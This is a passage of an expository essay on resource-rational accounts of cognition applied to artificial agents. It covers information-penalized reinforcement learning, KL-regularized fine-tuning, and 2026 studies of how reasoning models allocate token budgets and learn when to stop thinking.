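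We can test a cost per step in the same way. Suppose that someone would give up 10 cents to avoid finding the parity of 5 digits, and 20 cents for 10 digits. At 2 cents a digit, they should give up 40 cents for 20 digits. They should also give up about 40 cents to avoid another task with 20 similar steps, such as checking whether a row of 20 coins has an even number of heads. If they would give up only 5 cents to avoid the coins, either the steps aren't equally costly or steps are the wrong thing to count.

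None of the experiments described so far does all of this. Ho and colleagues set the penalty in their model in advance but didn't measure it. The planning experiments with the spider and the road trip used the same model, but the researchers estimated the penalty for a click separately for each person, and nobody took part in more than one experiment. Liu and colleagues also tested different people in each experiment. Devine and colleagues gave the same people several tasks but didn't measure how much information or how many steps each task took.

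A researcher who wants to run the full test must also settle the other assumptions beforehand: which operations the person can perform, what the person is trying to achieve, and which situations they expect. Otherwise the researcher could respond to a failed prediction by changing any of these instead of the cost. The price might reasonably differ between tasks, for instance because practice makes each step easier, but the theorist has to say by how much before seeing the second set of choices.

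## Does the account help in designing artificial agents?

Researchers who study people have to infer from their choices how much reward they will give up to process one less bit of information. Someone who builds an artificial agent can set this trade-off directly, as a penalty on information, and test whether the agent does better with the penalty than without it. Builders also have a practical interest in limits, because many AI systems now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and every word takes computing time that somebody pays for.

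### An agent that pays for information

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. SARSA, a standard learning rule, is named after what it uses at each step: the state, action, reward, next state and next action. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s,a), of the total reward that will follow each action in each state. After each step, it moves this estimate towards the reward it just received plus its estimate for the action it takes next.

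Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, changed one term to make MI-SARSA, where MI stands for mutual information. Their agent subtracts the information cost of each action from the reward before it learns:

r̂ = r − (1/β) · log[π(a|s) / P(a)]

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α · [r̂ + γ · Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, α sets how far the value moves at each step, and γ, a number below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The agent estimates P(a) with a running average of its own actions. Wu and Sims use β for the penalty per nat, which is 1/β here. Suppose the agent goes right on 40% of all its moves, but on 80% of its moves from one square. Going right from that square uses 0.69 nats, so with a penalty of one point per nat, a step that loses 1 point counts as losing 1.69.

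The agent then chooses by the softmax rule, with a temperature τ that sets how random its choices are. Write c for the price, 1/β. A short calculation shows where learning settles in a given state. The probability of an action is proportional to

P(a)^(c/(c+τ)) · exp[Q₀(s,a)/(c+τ)]

where Q₀ is the action's value before the charge for the current move. With c = 0 this is ordinary softmax choice, and when c is much larger than τ it approaches the formula for policy compression. A higher price therefore pulls the agent towards its usual moves and also makes its choices more random.

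Wu and Sims tested the rule in two small grid worlds, where the state is the agent's square and the actions are the four directions. In Frozen Lake, an 8-by-8 grid, reaching the goal earns 10 points, falling into a hole loses 10, and every step loses 1. In Cliff Walking, a 4-by-12 grid, every step also loses 1, and stepping off the cliff loses 100. They raised the penalty on policy complexity from 0 to 5 and averaged 50 runs at each level. As expected, a higher penalty led to simpler policies and lower rewards.

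Wu and Sims also predicted response times, by adding a fixed delay to the KL divergence between the policy in a square and the agent's overall action frequencies. With a heavier penalty on information, predicted times fell close to the minimum delay in most squares but stayed long beside the holes, near the goal and along the cliff. They set the constants arbitrarily and did not compare the predicted times with anyone's behaviour.

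In a further test, each agent learned 20 versions of a game in a row, with 100 attempts at each. The holes or some deadly monsters were in new places in each version. Wu and Sims compared the first 20 attempts in each new version with the last 20 in the previous one. Without a penalty, rewards fell sharply at each change. With a stronger penalty, they fell less and sometimes rose. But in both games, the reward at the end of each version fell steadily as the penalty grew.

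The smaller drop may not be an advantage, because an agent that earns little before the change has little to lose. Suppose one agent averages −10 points and falls to −40 after a change, while another averages −45 and falls to −50. The second has the smaller drop but the worse score both before and after. Wu and Sims similarly note that where rewards rose after a change, the heavily penalized agents were learning so slowly that they hadn't finished learning the old version. The penalty made the agents steadier, but there is no sign that it made them better. Minimum description length control did speed up the learning of related tasks, but it compressed a default policy that the agent could override.

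### A penalty that language models already have

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Developers then often fine-tune the model by rewarding the answers people prefer. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI subtracted a charge from this reward for departing from the original model, and the method became common. The fine-tuned model π maximizes

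E[R] − (1/β) · D(π ‖ p₀)

where R is the reward for an answer and p₀ is the distribution of answers from the model before fine-tuning. This is the problem that Ortega and Braun solved for a fixed prior, so the best policy is again p₀ multiplied by exp(βR) and rescaled. Suppose the original model gives a polite answer 10% of the time, and only polite answers earn a point. With exp(β) = 81, the odds of a polite answer are 0.1 × 81 to 0.9, or 9 to 1. The fine-tuned model is polite 90% of the time.

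Mathematically, then, fine-tuning resembles a person making an effort to override a habit, but the penalty for departing from the original model has a different purpose. Developers use it to keep the text fluent and to keep the model close to answers for which their reward estimates still hold. They base those estimates on a limited number of human judgments, which are a poor guide to text unlike the examples people judged. The penalty doesn't save computation, because producing a word takes the same amount whether or not the word departs from the original model.

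Other well-known methods use the same form. If the default treats all actions alike, the KL penalty becomes a bonus for varied behaviour, as in the maximum-entropy methods that Wu and Sims cite. Engineers use the formula to keep learning stable or to make an agent explore, so its success in engineering is poor evidence that minds have to limit the bits they use.

### Rewarding skills that an agent can reuse

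A penalty can also apply to the whole plan. In *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act in text-based games. They suspected that agents trained only on success pick up one-off tricks that don't carry over to new tasks, so they rewarded plans that a short list of reusable parts could describe. Like Moskovitz and colleagues, they started from the minimum description length principle.

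Their method, ReuseRL, first turns every successful attempt into a sequence of basic skills, such as explore, take, heat and deliver. It then builds a dictionary of phrases that recur across attempts, looking for the one that minimizes

(bits to store the dictionary) / (number of attempts) + average of (phrases needed × log₂ of the dictionary's size)

The household game has five basic skills, so the plan "explore, take, heat, deliver" needs four phrases at 2.32 bits each, or 9.3 bits. Adding "take, heat" as a sixth phrase shortens the plan to three phrases at 2.58 bits each, or 7.8 bits. Storing the new phrase takes 6.6 bits, so it saves bits overall once five attempts use it. During training, a successful agent loses part of its reward in proportion to the number of phrases in its plan, while failed attempts have no such penalty.

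Xu and colleagues compared this with plain training and with a simple charge per step. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Training | Household tasks, familiar kind | Household tasks, new kind | Cooking | Number puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 7 | 21 |
| Success only | 84 | 80 | 75 | 68 |
| Success, minus a charge per step | 96 | 92 | 64 | 77 |
| Success, minus a charge per phrase | 97 | 93 | 82 | 80 |

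The two penalties had different effects in the cooking game. Some ingredients arrive already cooked, and cooking them again burns them, but the recipe still says to cook them. Agents trained with a penalty per step tended to follow the recipe literally. Burned food accounted for 74% of their failures, compared with 21% after plain training and 3% with the penalty per phrase.

In the household tasks, the penalty per phrase beat the penalty per step by one scene out of 140 and two out of 134, which is no real difference. The number-puzzle result also depended on building the dictionary from both earlier and current batches of attempts. Without the earlier batches, the score fell to 69%, about the same as plain training. In the cooking game, leaving them out helped slightly. The researchers mainly used small models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, and they wrote the list of basic skills for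 each game by hand.

The dictionary in ReuseRL measures how regular a plan is, regardless of how much the plan depends on the situation. ReuseRL therefore doesn't test policy complexity and belongs with the theories that limit the length of a rule.

### An exam with one budget

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. They produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes more computation. A model with a fixed number of tokens has to divide them among questions, as a student divides time in an exam.

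Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, set such an exam. They gave seven models 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions at once, with the point value of each and one budget for the whole set. The models could answer in any order and skip questions. Five were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two were DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. The researchers then correlated the number of tokens a model used on a question with the question's position, difficulty and point value.

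| Tokens spent on a question, correlated with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How late it comes in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| How difficult it is | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| How many points it is worth | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked from the top down. Averaged over the three exam lengths, the correlation with position was −0.34, and the order in which they worked on questions closely followed the printed order (0.68). In the 20-question exam, the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions.

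Answering exam questions in order is sensible for an agent that can't tell how hard they are and earns the same for each. It is harder to defend when the exam shows that the points vary. Suppose an agent has 2,000 tokens. Question 1 would take 4,000 tokens for 10 points, while questions 2 and 3 would take 1,000 and 500 tokens for 10 and 5 points. An agent that starts with question 1 runs out of tokens and earns nothing, but it could earn 15 points by skipping to the other two.

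To find the questions worth attempting, Fan and colleagues had each model answer every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens, then ranked the questions by points per token. In the ten-question exams, the questions the models worked on had a 59% overlap with the best ones, the same as a random choice would have had. The models also spent 32% of their tokens on questions they had got wrong even with the large budget.

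When the researchers put the hardest questions first and made them worth the least, the two DeepSeek-V4 models mostly answered in the printed order and scored 16 to 19 points lower than on an easy-first exam. Telling models to plan their budget made most of them spread their tokens over more questions, without favouring the valuable ones. The researchers also had the models solve each question separately with an equal share of the budget. Average scores were then slightly lower than on the exam with 5 questions and about the same with 10, while all seven models scored higher with 20. Fan and colleagues didn't give the exam to people, who may also start with the first question.

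### Larger models and their own limits

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, tested 20 models, including members of the Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini families. Each model saw about 30 problems and had a budget of half the tokens it had used earlier to attempt them all. Before starting, it had to commit to an order for the problems and a number of tokens for each. On the researchers' scale, 0 is what a random order achieves, and 1 is what the model could achieve if it knew exactly which problems it would solve and how many tokens each would take.

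When the token numbers were only advice and each problem could use as many tokens as it needed, the plans scored 0.10 on average, barely better than a random order. The average was −0.60 when the numbers were binding, meaning that a model that sets aside 500 tokens for a problem that takes 600 loses the 500 tokens and earns nothing. Giving each chosen problem an equal share of the budget would have closed 57% of the gap between the two scores.

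The negative score exaggerates the failure. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta compared plans with binding token allocations against a random order without them, and they estimated the tokens each problem needed from a recorded answer. A model told it had 500 tokens might have found a shorter solution. But the plans did little better than chance even when the allocations were only advisory.

Agents that act over many steps can revise their plans as they go. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Instant, as they tried to solve a box-pushing puzzle, search for information, repair software and run a warehouse. They then replayed each attempt and, at each step, asked the same model how much more of its budget it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. In all 20 pairings of model and task, the models underestimated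 how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. On attempts that were going to fail, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

Stopping when the model classified the task as impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed attempts, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how else the tokens could be used. Suppose an agent tries 100 tasks at 10,000 tokens each and completes 60. If stopping early halves the tokens used on the 40 failures and loses three successes, it frees 200,000 tokens. At the agent's usual rate, that is enough to complete about 12 other tasks.

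### Long attempts that fail

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, used published data to compare six open reasoning models with people. The main task was 400 visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The models tended to reason longer on puzzles that took people longer (correlations of 0.16 to 0.30), so both responded to difficulty.

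On the same puzzle, however, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. Some people evidently gave up early, though not all. The quickest quarter of human failures involved a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The models' failed reasoning contained more words of hesitation, such as "wait" and "actually", than their successful reasoning of comparable length.

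The contrast was similar in a second task, on everyday physical and social situations, but less clear in a third, on logical relations. When Wang analysed people and models separately in the third task, successful attempts were longer in both groups. Each model made only five to eight errors in that task. The data also include just one attempt per model per puzzle, so the model analysis compares different models on the same puzzle. The four models with the most data solved only about 5% to 20% of the visual puzzles.

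Wang interprets the difference with a rule from metareasoning. Write V(now) for the value of giving the best current answer, V(next) for its value after one more step of thought, and κ for what the step costs. An agent should continue as long as

E[V(next)] − V(now) > κ

If a puzzle is worth €1 and a minute is worth 5 cents, a person should go on while the next minute has more than a 5% chance of producing the answer. A model trained with rewards for correct answers and no penalty for length has a κ of about zero, so it makes sense for it to continue while it has any chance of finding the answer. Its long failures are then consistent with its training objective, even if the person paying for the tokens would rather have stopped. Wang proposes giving the same model different budgets at random and checking whether accuracy keeps rising as the budget grows.

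Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, take a more favourable view. They gave models a table of trials in which two of up to 16 variables determined the outcome, and asked which two. A solver can check the pairs one at a time, or go through the trials and cross out what each one excludes. Four models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families mostly checked pairs when there were few variables and switched to crossing out as the number grew. They crossed out less, or hardly at all, when the outcome depended on whether exactly one of the two variables was on.

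That exception makes sense for a solver with limited memory. Suppose 8 of 16 variables are on. If a positive outcome requires both of the right variables to be on, one positive trial rules out the 8 that are off, and the solver only has to remember the other 8. Under the "exactly one" rule, a positive trial rules out 56 of the 120 possible pairs but no single variable, so the solver has to keep track of the 64 remaining pairs. The models also wrote more when there were more variables or trials. Hu and colleagues conclude that a sensible use of limited resources emerges without any reward for saving tokens.

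The evidence on strategy is stronger than the evidence on length. Harder problems need more steps, so any solver that writes its steps down will write more, whether or not it stops at the right point. Hu and colleagues accept that the length could instead reflect how well a model keeps track of intermediate results. Their models also never had to choose between problems, so the finding is compatible with the exam, where models used more tokens on harder questions once they had started them but did little to select which ones to start.

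### Teaching models when to stop

Several groups have tried to train the missing skill. Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, trained a second, small model to supervise an unchanged reasoning model. At the end of each paragraph of reasoning, the controller lets the model continue or prompts it to be briefer, skip ahead, or stop and answer. Its training rewards correct answers, with a bonus when they are shorter. With a reasoning model of 7 billion parameters, average accuracy over seven tests rose by 4.7 points and the text became 53% shorter. The same controller also raised accuracy by 2.9 points, with a similar reduction in length, on a reasoning model that was not used in its training.

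The bonus depends on an answer's length relative to other correct answers to the same question. Three correct answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens would earn all, half and none of the bonus, respectively, and so would three of 100, 200 and 300 tokens. The controller therefore doesn't learn a fixed penalty per token. The reward also leaves out the controller's own computation, although the controller processes the growing text at every pause.

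In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to estimate how long each problem will take before solving it, and to skip the hopeless ones. Each exam had three problems and a limit of 1,024 or 512 tokens. The headline gain of 417% comes from the harder exams with 512 tokens, where the model scored 0.93 out of 3, against 0.18 for the best rival method on the same model. A version that went through similar training without predicting length scored 0.68 there, and with 1,024 tokens it did slightly better than the full method (1.19 against 1.12). Most of the gain came from practising under a token limit, and predicting length helped only when tokens were very scarce.

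Another approach makes the reward for brevity depend on how easy the problem is. Using such a reward, *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) raised the share of hard competition problems that a small model solved within three tries from 46% to 56%, with 28% fewer tokens. The model also improved on easier school problems, but it used 78% more tokens on them, the opposite of what was intended. Another model, trained on the same problems without this reward, solved 58% of the competition problems with even fewer tokens. The improvement may come more from practice than from learning when to think.

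Training also partly improved the estimates that Lin and colleagues asked for. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to judge correctly whether a task was still feasible about 90% of the time, up from 26%. Even after further training, the true remaining cost fell within its predicted range only 47% of the time.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) used much stronger models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and changed only the instructions and the surrounding software. One copy of the model acts as a controller and assigns work to others. In each round, it updates a short account of progress, lists possible next steps, judges which is worth the resources it would use, given the remaining budget, and assigns the chosen work. The comparison system has the same workers but picks each step in a single call to the model. Both systems had the same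 limit on calls, including the controller's.

At the largest budgets, the system with the elaborate controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 3.6 to 4.2 points depending on the test. It solved 79% to 84% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the set that Wang used. But at the smallest budget on a programming test, Opus 4.8 scored 57% with the controller and 63% without. Gigerenzer and Todd's objection, that deciding when to stop can take as much effort as solving the problem, holds here when the budget is small.

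The systems had equal allowances but didn't use them equally. On the programming test, GPT-5.5 without the controller stopped after about 18% of its 1,200 calls, while the system with the controller used nearly all of them, so some of the gain may come from making more calls. More calls weren't enough by themselves, though, since Opus 4.8 without the controller doubled its calls as its allowance grew and gained only 2.6 points. These studies don't cover the newer models that all three companies have since released.

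### Limits that machines don't share

Thomas Griffiths, who developed resource-rational analysis with Lieder, argued in 2020 that much of human intelligence is a response to three limits. People have one short life, so they have to learn quickly from little data. They have one brain, so they break large problems into parts. They can share what they know only through slow channels such as speech, so they have built up knowledge over generations by teaching. Engineers can loosen all three limits. A model can train on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, run on more processors, and pass everything it has learned to another machine as an exact copy.

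A habit or heuristic that is the best response to a human limit may not be the best response to a different limit. Ben did well to ignore gardens when he had seen two pairs of houses, but there is no reason for a program with records of a million sales to do so. The limit on policy complexity is even harder to find in a machine. A language model normally processes its whole prompt whatever answer it gives, so letting its answer depend on less of the prompt saves almost no computation. Each further step of reasoning does take more computation. In the game with 20 binary digits, finding the parity step by step would take a model many more tokens than reading the first digit, although both rules have a policy complexity of 1 bit.

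For current reasoning models, a penalty per step of reasoning is a better starting point than a penalty per bit of information. It is also easier to test, because the money and time each token takes are known. A researcher can use these to set the penalty in the formula for when to stop thinking, instead of estimating it from the choices the formula is meant to explain.

Machines still have limits, and some resemble ours. Without the separate controller, the agents of Dahal and colleagues carried histories of more than a million characters on the longest runs, and language models have trouble finding what matters in text that long. The controller's running notes took thousands to tens of thousands of characters, and each worker saw only the earlier results that the controller picked for it. Dahal and colleagues suspect that this helped, though they did not test it separately. An agent in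 an unfamiliar setting may also have only a few examples to learn from, however much text it has trained on. A household robot that runs a small network on its own battery, in a kitchen it has never seen, shares more of a person's limits than a language model in a data centre does, so human shortcuts are more likely to suit it.
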